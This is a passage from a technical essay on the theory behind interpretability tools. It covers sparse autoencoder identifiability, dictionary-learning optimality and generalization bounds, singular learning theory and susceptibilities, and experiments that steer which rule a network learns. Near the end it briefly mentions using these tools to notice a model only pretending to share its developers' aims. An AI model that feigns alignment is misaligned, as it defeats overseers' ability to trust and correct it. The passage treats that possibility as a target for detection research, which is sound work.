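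The results on this benchmark are more encouraging than the theory. A TopK SAE with 16,000 latents found 84.9% of the true directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length 1, so identical directions score 1.) SAEs with ReLU or JumpReLU found none at that threshold. So training doesn't necessarily end in a wrong solution just because one exists, and the choice of activation function seems to matter a great deal. Tang and colleagues propose narrowing the possible solutions further by anchoring, which ties some latents to directions the researcher already knows. This raised the TopK figure to 87.6%, counting only unanchored features.

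Anchoring on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, raised recovery from zero to about 24%. But both the anchors and the "true" directions in that test were averages over labelled classes of images, so part of the gain may come simply from building the expected kind of answer into the SAE.

This theory gets closer to a network's computation than Cui and colleagues' does, because it covers transcoders. But it assumes that a layer's inputs and outputs are both linear combinations of the same features. It therefore can't describe a layer that computes new features from old ones, which is presumably most of what layers do.

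### Agreement between two training runs

Researchers can't check whether an SAE has found a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of them. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) therefore use a testable definition in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. An SAE is nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the latents. They call this a bare minimum for interpretation, because if two runs imply different mechanisms for the same network, at least one must be wrong.

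Two runs could agree on a dictionary and still differ in their codes. Suppose the dictionary contains $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and the two directions at 45° to them, $r_1$ and $r_2$. Any activation in the plane is a combination of the first pair and also of the second. One encoder could always use the first pair and another the second, both with two active latents and no error. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that there is a dictionary for which every sparse continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

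They rule out such dictionaries with a condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For a dictionary $V$ and a sparse code $z$, it requires

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\le\|Vz\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|^2 .$$

If $\delta$ is below 1, no nonzero code can produce the zero vector. The four-direction dictionary fails this test because $(1,0)+(0,1)-\sqrt2\,r_1=0$. Checking every combination of latents would take too long, so Nelson and colleagues require the inequality only for combinations formed by pooling the active latents of two observed inputs.

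Their main theorem concerns two SAEs that satisfy this condition and reconstruct practically every input with an error of at most $\epsilon$. If no two latents always fire together and their strengths vary enough, the dictionaries and codes of the two SAEs agree up to differences that shrink to zero as $\epsilon$ does.

Three variants change the standard TopK SAE in steps to bring it closer to these conditions. AbsTopK keeps the latents with the largest absolute values, so their strengths can be negative. iSAE adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards satisfying the inequality above. iSAE-ME also replaces the single encoding step with five rounds of correction. All SAEs in the comparison had 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time. In the table, "code overlap" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

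| Model | Artificial data: error | Artificial data: code overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: code overlap | Pythia-160M: dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

On artificial data the theory works very well. Plain TopK scored poorly there partly because the 4,096 artificial features had both positive and negative strengths, so TopK would have needed two latents for each. The step from iSAE to iSAE-ME is more informative. Nelson and colleagues also computed codes from the learned dictionaries with a slower, classical algorithm, which raised the overlap between runs from 0.487 to 0.914 for the AbsTopK dictionaries. Those dictionaries were therefore already good, and the low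 overlap came from the one-step encoder.

The pattern reverses on Pythia-160M, where iSAE-ME has the lowest error and the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the remaining obstacle. There may also be no fixed sparse dictionary that generates these activations, in which case the error would never get small enough for the theorem to apply. With activations scaled to length 1, an error of 0.148 is about 15% of the squared length, and a guarantee about what happens as the error approaches zero doesn't limit how far apart two runs may be at 15%.

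Better agreement between runs also didn't make the latents clearly more useful. The four models scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on a standard test of whether latents pick out known concepts. Even perfect agreement would depend only on the activations and the fitting procedure, so the two networks that recognise cows using different later layers would pass the agreement test with the same dictionary.

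### Conditions that assume no true features

All of these theorems assume either that a true dictionary generated the data or that some dictionary fits it almost perfectly. Dorrell assumes neither and asks what a dictionary must look like if it is optimal for a given dataset. He builds on work by Rémi Gribonval and Karin Schnass, who derived such conditions in 2010 for dictionaries that form a basis. He keeps the usual loss, with an L1 penalty and nonnegative strengths, but ignores the encoder and lets each input have the best possible code.

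The main condition concerns what the other latents do while a given latent is off. Write $f_j(x)$ for the strength of latent $j$ on input $x$, $\bar f_j$ for its average over the data, and $d_j$ for its direction. In an optimal dictionary, every latent $i$ satisfies

$$\big(1-d_i\cdot d_1,\;\dots,\;1-d_i\cdot d_M\big)\in\operatorname{conv}\left\{\left(\frac{f_1(x)}{\bar f_1},\dots,\frac{f_M(x)}{\bar f_M}\right):\ f_i(x)=0\right\}.$$

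Here conv is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the points in the braces. If latent $i$ is perpendicular to all the others, the left side is 1 in every entry except the $i$-th. The condition then requires that some weighted average of the inputs where $i$ is off has every other latent at its average strength. Roughly, the other latents must be able to activate without $i$. If another latent's direction is partly aligned with that of $i$, its required strength is lower, and if the two directions are opposite, it is twice the average.

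Let latent $i$ stand for "dog" and latent $j$ for "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is also off, so the only value available on the right-hand side is 0. The condition becomes $1-d_i\cdot d_j=0$, which means that the two directions are identical. A dictionary with separate latents for a general property and a special case of it can therefore never be optimal, whatever the angle between their directions.

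We can see the pressure at work by following one small change. Let "dog" and "labrador" have perpendicular directions, and let both fire at strength 1 on a labrador, for a penalty of 2. Reduce "dog" to $1-\epsilon$ on labradors and tilt the "labrador" direction slightly towards "dog" to make up the difference. The reconstruction stays the same, and the penalty is now

$$(1-\epsilon)+\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}\approx 2-\epsilon+\tfrac12\epsilon^2,$$

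which is lower. The tilt does no harm elsewhere because "labrador" never fires without "dog". The penalty keeps falling until $\epsilon=1$, when "dog" no longer fires on labradors at all. That is feature absorption. If labradors could occur without dogs, tilting the direction would spoil the reconstruction of those inputs, and the argument would fail.

Feature splitting can satisfy the condition in a similar way. Latents for labradors, poodles and other breeds are mutually exclusive, and Dorrell shows that perpendicular latents for mutually exclusive categories satisfy the condition as long as some inputs belong to none of them. He describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the categories is "a dog of some other breed". This objective would split up "dog" even if the network represents it as a direction, so the network may well have such a direction when the dictionary has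 latents only for breeds.

A related condition determines what the dictionary can leave out. An optimal dictionary with a "dog" latent can't leave a separate "labrador" direction in the reconstruction error, for the same reason as before, so it has to represent that direction with its existing latents. But a pattern that varies freely while each latent is off can stay in the error indefinitely. The dictionary can leave out more when the L1 penalty is stronger.

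In SAEs trained on Gemma 2, some latents are active on 10 to 50% of inputs and come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Dorrell also explains these pairs. He solves the problem exactly for a quantity that varies along a single line. When the penalty is small, one latent is enough if the quantity is at its lowest value more than half the time. Otherwise the optimum uses two opposite latents, one for each side of the median.

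Suppose two latents with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ fire on an input with strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$. A single latent pointing along their sum could replace them at strength $\|s_1d_1+s_2d_2\|$, which is less than $s_1+s_2$ unless the two directions coincide. So if the number of latents is unlimited, the best dictionary never uses two at once. Its latents correspond to rays, the half-lines from the decoder's bias through the data, and inputs on the same ray can share a latent. Inputs very close to the bias don't need one. Splitting therefore continues until each ray has its own latent. Gao and colleagues' extreme case, a latent for every point, is close to the dictionary that minimizes this objective at unlimited width.

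This makes it hard to regard the number of latents as a fact to discover about a network. A wider dictionary gives finer categories because the objective rewards them, and the optimum at each width depends on the distribution of the activations. The derivation doesn't use the network's weights, so the same conditions would hold for photographs or brain recordings.

### How many activations a dictionary needs

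There is another classical guarantee, which concerns the reconstruction error on fresh data and doesn't need true features either. Daniel Vainsencher, Shie Mannor and Alfred Bruckstein proved it in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (2011). Suppose that activations have length at most 1, that we draw $n$ of them independently from a distribution, and that the strengths in each code add up to at most $\Lambda$. Then, with high probability and for every dictionary of $M$ directions in $d$ dimensions at the same time, the average error on the sample differs from the expected error on new activations by at most about

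$$\sqrt{\frac{dM\,\log(\Lambda n)}{n}} .$$

The factor $dM$ comes from a counting argument. For one dictionary chosen in advance, the average error over $n$ samples approaches the expected error at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. But training picks the best of infinitely many dictionaries, and the one it picks may fit the sample well only by chance. Moving every direction by at most $\eta$ changes the reconstruction by at most $\Lambda\eta$, so a fine grid of dictionaries can approximate all of them. Such a grid has about $(3/\eta)^{dM}$ members, and the possible gap between sample error and expected error grows with the logarithm of that number, $dM\log(3/\eta)$.

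For an SAE with 24,576 latents on 768-dimensional activations, $dM$ is about 19 million, so the sample has to be much larger than that for the bound to be informative. Nelson and colleagues trained a smaller dictionary, with $dM$ of about 3 million, on 512 million tokens. If we set the constants to 1, the bound is about 0.35, more than twice the error they measured. The bound also assumes independent samples, but their activations weren't independent because neighbouring words come from the same text. And it applies to the best available code, while an SAE uses the code its encoder computes, which may be worse.

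Nishant Mehta and Alexander Gray came closer to a result about predictions in *Sparsity-Based Generalization Bounds for Predictive Sparse Coding* (2013). They consider learning a dictionary together with a linear model that predicts a label from the sparse code, and they bound the error of those predictions on new inputs. The bound depends on how stable the codes are when the dictionary changes slightly, and Nelson and colleagues found that kind of stability lacking. But the linear model is new and fitted to the codes, so its error is a different quantity from the error of the network that produced the activations.

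Both bounds lapse on a shifted distribution. Let $P$ be the distribution of the training activations, $Q$ another distribution, and $h(x)$ the dictionary's error on $x$. The error we care about is

$$\mathbb E_Q[h]=\mathbb E_P[h]+\big(\mathbb E_Q[h]-\mathbb E_P[h]\big).$$

More data from $P$ gives a better estimate of the first term but doesn't change the second. For the merged cow-and-grass latent, the bound correctly predicts a tiny error on further photos of cows on grass. A billion more of these photos would make us more confident in that prediction, but wouldn't help us predict the error on a photo of a cow on a beach. To conclude anything about $Q$, we need either data from $Q$ or an assumption about how it relates to $P$.

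### A test on more distant data

We can check Dorrell's conditions on data from $Q$. A dictionary should satisfy them on any distribution for which it is optimal, so if it breaks them on $Q$, it isn't optimal for $Q$. Dorrell tested an existing SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, trained on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. On about 65,000 tokens of OpenWebText, he checked all 14 million ordered pairs among the 3,700 most active latents, and none broke the condition. He also found no violations on English Wikipedia or two other broad collections of mostly English text.

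Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, usually between latents that had become related in a new way. One latent responds to French words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it was active so often that a latent for "as" and "like" never fired without it, though the two seldom fire together on OpenWebText. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces became the general property, and a latent that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary prose fired only when the stray-space latent did.

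Dorrell also applied the same SAE to other layers of GPT-2, on the same text:

| Layer | Share of variance the SAE failed to rebuild | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

He concludes that the SAE fails increasingly as the data become more distant. The earlier layers support this, but layer 10 doesn't fit well, because its reconstruction is worse than always guessing the average activation, yet only three pairs violate the condition. At layer 7, the unexplained variance has doubled, but the test detects no violations. Of the 22 violations at layer 6, 18 involve a single latent that had started to fire on every token near the beginning of a text.

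Part of the reason is that a pair of latents can pass easily. A single token on which "labrador" fires strongly without "dog" can be enough. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy them and still be far from optimal. Dorrell applied a stricter test, which considers larger groups of latents together, to 25 latents that were already close to failing. None failed on the English collections, two failed on code and three on Python. A violation is therefore good evidence that a dictionary no longer suits the data, but the absence of violations is only weak evidence that it still does. Reconstruction error seems to be a more sensitive sign of a poor fit.

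Neither measure uses GPT-2's predictions. The islands latent would violate the condition on Python code whether the model completed the code correctly or produced nonsense, because the test compares latents only with one another.

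## The case for starting from training: singular learning theory and susceptibilities

The theorems of dictionary learning take a network's activations as given and leave out how training produced them. Another group of researchers starts from the learning process and defines a network's internal structure by how the network would change if its training data changed. Much of this work comes from the research organisation Timaeus and the mathematician Daniel Murfet. It is based on singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed over about twenty years.

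### Many weights, one function

Many theorems of classical statistics assume that any change to a model's parameters changes its predictions, but some changes to a neural network's parameters have no effect. If we double the weights going into a ReLU neuron and halve the weights coming out of it, the network computes the same function. In the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet treats this symmetry as fairly boring, because we can tell that a network has it from its architecture alone. He is more interested in changes that have no effect at some solutions but do at others. For example, if a solution gives a neuron no influence on the output, the weights going into that neuron can take any value.

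The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights. Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the loss $L$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is below $L(w^*)+\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^\lambda$, so

$$\lambda=-\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\log_2\frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}.$$

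In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) interpret $\lambda$ as the number of bits of information needed to halve the distance to the best solution.

Murfet's example has ten weights. If the loss near the minimum is $w_1^2+\dots+w_{10}^2$, the weight settings with loss below $\epsilon$ form a ball of radius $\sqrt\epsilon$. Its volume is proportional to $\epsilon^5$, so $\lambda=5$. If the loss is a sum of only eight squares, two weights can change without affecting the loss, and $\lambda=4$. A solution with a lower $\lambda$ is simpler in the sense that the loss constrains fewer directions in weight space.

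### Fit against complexity

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and updates it as data come in. The result is the posterior. After $n$ examples, the posterior probability of a region $U$ around a solution is proportional to

$$Z_n(U)=\int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the examples and $\varphi$ is the prior. Watanabe showed that, under technical conditions,

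$$F_n(U)=-\log Z_n(U)= n\,L_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n+\text{smaller terms}.$$

$F_n$ is the free energy, and the region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. The second term comes from the volume of the weights that contribute to the integral. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ add almost nothing. The rest fill a volume of about $(1/n)^\lambda$, whose negative logarithm is $\lambda\log n$.

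Suppose a simple solution has loss 0.502 and coefficient 10, and a complex one has loss 0.500 and coefficient 60. If we ignore the smaller terms, their free energies are as follows.

| Examples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,112 | 5,553 |
| 317,000 | 159,261 | 159,260 |
| 1,000,000 | 502,138 | 500,829 |

The complex solution fits better from the start, but its advantage of $0.002\,n$ exceeds its penalty of $50\log n$ only after about 317,000 examples. The posterior switches abruptly from the simple solution to the complex one because the odds are exponential in the difference between the advantage and the penalty. At 10,000 examples, the odds favour the simple solution by a factor of about $e^{440}$.

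This worries Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues because the behaviour developers want may depend on many special cases and so be more complex than a shortcut. A learner with limited data could settle on the shortcut even if the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss.

If two solutions have equal losses, the posterior favours the one with the lower coefficient, by a factor that grows like $n$ to the power of the difference between the coefficients. This could in principle tell us which of several solutions training will produce, but not when their coefficients are equal. Suppose the last layer of a cow classifier outputs $a$ times the strength of "cow" plus $b$ times the strength of "grass", and the right answer for a photo with a cow is 1. Every training photo with a cow also has grass, so the loss on it is $(a+b-1)^2$. Network A, which uses the cow, has $(a,b)=(1,0)$, and network B,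 which uses the grass, has $(0,1)$. Both lie on the line $a+b=1$, where the loss is zero. At each point one direction is constrained and one is free, so both networks have a coefficient of ½, and only the prior can favour one of them.

The coefficients could differ if the networks also had to learn their features. If recognising a cow's shape takes more constrained weights than recognising a patch of green, the posterior will favour the grass detector.

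The free energy also gives a result about network generalization. The ratio $Z_{n+1}/Z_n$, taken over all weights, is the probability that the Bayesian learner assigned to example $n+1$ before seeing it. The increase in free energy is therefore the learner's loss on a fresh example, and on average it is about

$$L(w^*)+\lambda\big(\log(n+1)-\log n\big)\approx L(w^*)+\frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

The SAE loss has no counterpart to this formula. However, the formula applies to a learner that averages its predictions over the whole posterior, and only to fresh examples from the training distribution.

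### How a component responds to a change in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use the same posterior to study parts of a network. Let $\phi(w)$ be any quantity that depends on the weights. Mix a small share $h$ of new data into the training distribution, and write $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ for the average of $\phi$ over the resulting posterior. The susceptibility $\chi$ is the rate at which this average changes:

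$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\;L_{\text{new}}-L\big].$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss shapes the posterior, $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new data, and the covariance is over the original posterior. The second equality follows from differentiating $e^{-n\beta L}$ and its normalising constant. We can therefore estimate the network's response without retraining it, by sampling weights from the original posterior and measuring how $\phi$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ vary together.

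To study a component $C$, such as an attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text), Baker and colleagues freeze all the other weights. Their $\phi_C$ is the increase in the overall loss when only the weights of $C$ move. Its average is closely related to the local learning coefficient of the component, so they describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of that coefficient. If the new data consist of one token $y$ after one context $x$, with loss $\ell_{xy}$, the susceptibility is

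$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big].$$

Suppose the component has one weight, and moving it by $v$ raises the overall loss by $v^2$. There are two equally common tokens, and the move raises the loss on the first by $3v^2$ and lowers the loss on the second by $v^2$. The first token has susceptibility $-2\operatorname{Var}(v^2)$ and the second $+2\operatorname{Var}(v^2)$. The component helps the network predict the first token, which Baker and colleagues call expression, and hinders its prediction of the second, which they call suppression.

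The choice of $\phi$ determines whether susceptibility distinguishes the two cow classifiers. If we add photos of a cow on a beach to the data, the loss on those photos is $(a-1)^2$. When $\phi$ is the loss on the original photos, A and B have exactly the same susceptibility, because the beach photos' extra pull on B averages out when nearby weights vary equally in both directions. When $\phi$ is the weight $a$, the susceptibility is zero for A, which already handles beaches, and positive for B.

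*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes susceptibilities as related to generalization by construction, through singular learning theory. This is true in a limited sense. A susceptibility estimates how the posterior would change if the network had trained on slightly different data. But people who worry about distribution shift usually want to know how the trained network will behave on different data, with its weights fixed.

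### Why similar tokens respond alike

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) explains why susceptibilities should reveal patterns in language. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the probability of token $y$ after context $x$. These probabilities form a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. The singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of modes, each of which pairs a pattern over contexts with a pattern over tokens.

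In a small example of theirs, three equally common contexts all end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first context and a newline always follows the second. After the third, each follows half the time:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&1&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

This table has two modes. The stronger one combines all three contexts with both continuations. The weaker one contrasts the first context with the second, and capitalised words with newlines. The ambiguous context has zero weight in this weaker mode.

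Let $v_\alpha(x)$ be the weight of context $x$ in the context pattern of mode $\alpha$, and $u_\beta(y)$ the weight of token $y$ in the token pattern of mode $\beta$. With suitable scaling, these patterns form a complete set of building blocks, so we can write the loss on any token as

$$\ell_{xy}(w)=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\Phi_{\alpha\beta}(w),\qquad s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)=v_\alpha(x)\,u_\beta(y).$$

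The numbers $s_{\alpha\beta}$ depend only on the language, and $\Phi_{\alpha\beta}(w)$ is the part of the network's loss that belongs to one pair of patterns. Covariance is linear, so the susceptibilities split up in the same way:

$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi,$$

where $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the response to one pair of patterns and $\bar\chi$ is the same for every token. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their numbers $s_{\alpha\beta}$ are similar, and so are their susceptibilities. Two tokens can also respond alike because the network hasn't learned the mode that distinguishes them.

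This derivation connects patterns in the data to responses in the network without assuming that the network stores features as directions. But nobody can compute the modes of real language, because that would require knowing the true probability of every token after every context. Gordon and colleagues therefore group tokens by their measured responses and conjecture that the groups correspond to strong modes.

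Eric Michaud and colleagues had a similar idea in 2023. They proposed that networks learn discrete units of knowledge or skill, which they called quanta, and looked for them by grouping tokens whose losses have similar gradients. The two approaches are closely related because, if we add a little random noise to the weights, the covariance between the losses on two tokens is proportional to the dot product of their gradients. Gordon and colleagues note that most of the groups Michaud's team found each involved predicting one particular token. Samuel Marks and colleagues later combined this grouping with SAEs, using latents to trace the circuits behind the groups.

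### What susceptibilities found in small transformers

Baker and colleagues tested their method on a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. Earlier work had identified its induction circuit, a group of heads that continues repeated sequences. If "Prior Art" has appeared once, the circuit predicts "Art" the next time "Prior" appears. The team measured the susceptibility of every head to 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and used principal component analysis to find the main ways the responses varied.

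The first component was nearly the same for all heads and seemed to reflect where words begin and end. The second separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in all four networks, which were trained from different random starts. The third had a less clear connection to matching brackets. The induction circuit result is good evidence that susceptibilities can recover a known mechanism, but the signal is subtle. The second component accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in one layer and 0.4% in the other, compared with 95% and 99% for the first.

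Gordon and colleagues looked for unknown patterns in Pythia-14M, using 780,000 tokens in context from 13 kinds of text. They linked each token to the tokens with the most similar responses and searched for groups with many internal links and few external ones. This gave 510 clusters. The clusters separated asterisks for multiplication from asterisks for italics, and opening quotation marks from closing ones. One cluster contained the letters h, u, y, o and w, but only where they were variables after a multiplication sign.

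They also tested whether the loss mattered by replacing the posterior with random noise around the trained weights. This produced only 288 clusters, which were smaller, contained less varied tokens, and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The posterior clearly contributes, but much of the clustering appears without it.

To compare the clusters with SAE latents, they used existing SAEs for three layers of Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M. A latent matched a cluster if it was unusually active on the target token, compared with the surrounding text, in at least 80% of the contexts sampled from the cluster. By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Most of the matched latents were unusually active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so they weren't just active everywhere.

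Gordon and colleagues caution against reading too much into the 50.8%. Several latents usually fire on a token, while their method puts each token in at most one cluster, so the two methods could disagree about a token even if both were right. The comparison also only started from clusters and looked for matching latents. At most 259 of the 98,304 latents in the three SAEs appear in the reported matches. Many clusters contain a single token in a particular role, and latents of this kind are also common. The overlap shows that two quite different methods find some of the same patterns, but both could be picking up regularities in the text, so the matched latents may not be the units the network computes with.

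The method found 358 clusters in Pythia-31M but only 241 to 311 in each of the four larger models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. We would expect larger models to have learned more patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest the counts could be lower because sampling is harder with more weights, distances are noisier with more components, and responses to more modes may blur together. When they measured the responses of tokens from Pythia-14M's clusters in the larger models, the clusters stayed together, so the patterns seem to persist even where the method doesn't find them.

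### Changing the data to choose the algorithm

A theory of how data shapes a network should also tell us how to change the data to get a different network. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. If $d\mu$ is a small change in the quantities that describe the network's structure and $dh$ a small change in the data, the susceptibilities form a matrix with $d\mu=\chi\,dh$. For a desired change $d\mu$, the smallest suitable change in the data is

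$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu,$$

where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which plays the role of an inverse for matrices that don't have one.

They first applied this to the induction circuit. They selected tokens by susceptibility and retrained the 3-million-parameter transformer with the loss on those tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With a weight of 4, they formed earlier, and often three formed instead of one or two. The theory predicts this, but most people would guess it too, since the selected tokens were mainly repeated sequences.

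In their second experiment, which is more impressive, a transformer classifies strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data exclude strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't correctly nested. A network can therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Accuracy on the excluded strings shows which rule a network has learned, since it is near 1 if the network checks nesting and near 0 if it only counts.

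Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks to find strings that would raise the learning coefficient of one rule more than that of the other. They built two new training sets with more of these strings, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
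| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both rules give the same answer on every added string, so the new data contained no direct evidence of which rule was right. The experiment is closer to changing the cow classifier by adding more photos of cows on grass than to the easy solution of adding photos of cows on beaches.

As intended, the "almost nested" strings raised the nesting rule's coefficient and left the counting rule's nearly unchanged. The "almost equal" strings were supposed to raise the counting rule's coefficient, but they lowered both coefficients, and the nesting rule's fell more. The networks still moved in the intended direction, but for a different reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a first-order approximation.

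This is some of the best evidence that a theory of training can predict generalization beyond the training distribution. But the researchers already knew both rules, and they had identified networks that followed each one by testing them on the excluded strings. With a language model, we usually don't know what the competing solutions are. The experiment also didn't need SAE latents, because it used the learning coefficient of the whole network.

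### Following latents through training

SAEs can also help explain training if researchers apply them to several snapshots of the same network. One way is to train a crosscoder, with a single set of latents and a separate decoder for each snapshot. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains that the crosscoder's penalty pushes a latent's decoder direction towards zero for snapshots that don't share the latent, which helps show which snapshots it belongs to.

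*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to pairs and triplets of snapshots from language model pretraining. Replacing the activations with the reconstructions usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2. For snapshots far apart in training, the increase was about 0.35 and more latents never fired. A latent's importance could also shift between snapshots. For one latent for the word fragment "ans", 53% of its total effect on the model's output came at the first of three snapshots and 15% at the last. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) uses a different method, SAE-Track, to produce a continuous series of SAEs along the training run.

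Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven points in the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched latents from different snapshots if the latents' activity on the same 20,000 tokens was similar enough. About 50 latents in each model stayed recognisable through most of training. Of these, 73% in Pythia-160M and 59% in Pythia-410M were present after the first 1% of training.

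These long-lived latents also seemed to matter more. Removing all of them from Pythia-410M raised its loss by 0.52, compared with 0.14 for a similar number of latents that were equally central but had a shorter history. In Pythia-160M the figures were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping margins of error. If this holds up, two latents that look alike in the finished network can differ in importance because of their history, which an ordinary SAE can't reveal.

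However, about a third of the long-lived latents were already weakly active before training began, when the weights were random, so they can't have started as something the network learned. Tracking also shows when latents appear but not why. No equation connects the appearance of a latent to the loss or the data, whereas the susceptibility formula does this for a component.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

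Engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss on small batches of data. The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian learner, which computes a posterior instead. Murfet acknowledged on AXRP that nobody had rigorously justified the step from one kind of learning to the other, and in *Patterning* he and Wang still call the correspondence a hypothesis.

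Some evidence suggests that SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments by Liam Carroll and others in which transformers learned a regression task. SGD first approached a general solution with a low learning coefficient, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. A Bayesian learner would move between these solutions in the same order as it received more data.

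The bracket experiment suggests that SGD matches the posterior only loosely. Both rules reach essentially zero loss on the original data, so with enough data the posterior should concentrate almost entirely on the rule with the lower coefficient. Yet which rule a network learns depends on the random seed and the order of the data. Unless the two coefficients are almost equal, SGD isn't simply sampling from the posterior. Patterning only requires that the coefficients influence how often SGD finds each rule, and they may still do so.

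These quantities are also hard to estimate. Researchers can't sample the posterior of a whole network, so they sample near the trained weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps. Baker and colleagues say that the quality of this sampling is their main limitation and that the effect of its settings is still poorly understood.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) found that sampling in Pythia-1B with the standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained solution. When Ji and colleagues kept the samples close enough to the trained weights to preserve the predictions, the result reflected only the prior.

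They therefore restricted the samples explicitly to the region where predictions stay the same, and also measured the ordinary curvature of the loss there. If the loss is exactly quadratic, with curvature $\mu_i$ in direction $i$, the estimate of the learning coefficient for one component is

$$\frac12\sum_i\frac{\tau r^2\mu_i}{1+\tau r^2\mu_i},$$

where $r$ limits how far the weights can move and $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss restrains them. Each strongly curved direction adds about ½ and each flat one adds nothing, as in Murfet's example. An estimate of this kind may therefore contain little that a standard measure of curvature doesn't already provide.

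Ji and colleagues compared these measurements with a circuit for matching brackets, which they had identified separately by intervening on the model. Across 154 training snapshots, changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its causal effect on the predictions. The median correlation was 0.51, but much of it came from a trend across the whole model. Other geometric measures were more specific to individual components. The geometry of the loss therefore carries information about mechanisms at this scale, but total curvature locates them only roughly.

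Model size remains a limitation. Ji and colleagues mention applications of related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. The detailed results on clusters and on changing the data come from much smaller networks. Baker and colleagues expect no major obstacle to scaling, but their method needs separate samples for every component. For Pythia-1.4B, Gordon and colleagues used ten machines with four high-end GPUs each, for runs of up to five days. They found fewer than half as many clusters as in a model a hundredth of the size.

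## The case for using features without a theory, and the evidence from new data

Researchers have already trained SAEs on much larger networks than those used in most of the susceptibility results, and many people who use SAEs see no reason to wait for a theory. On this view, we should judge an SAE like any other instrument, by giving it a task and comparing its results with those of simpler methods.

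Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this position in a 2025 post. They think current SAEs are far from capturing a true set of concepts inside a network, and they aren't sure that such a set exists. But they think an imperfect description might still be enough to debug a strange failure or to notice that a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. If SAEs will eventually help with tasks like these, they argue, SAEs should already let researchers do something that is hard to do without them. In the comments, Samuel Marks argued similarly that if interpretability in general is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful now.

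### Known and unknown concepts

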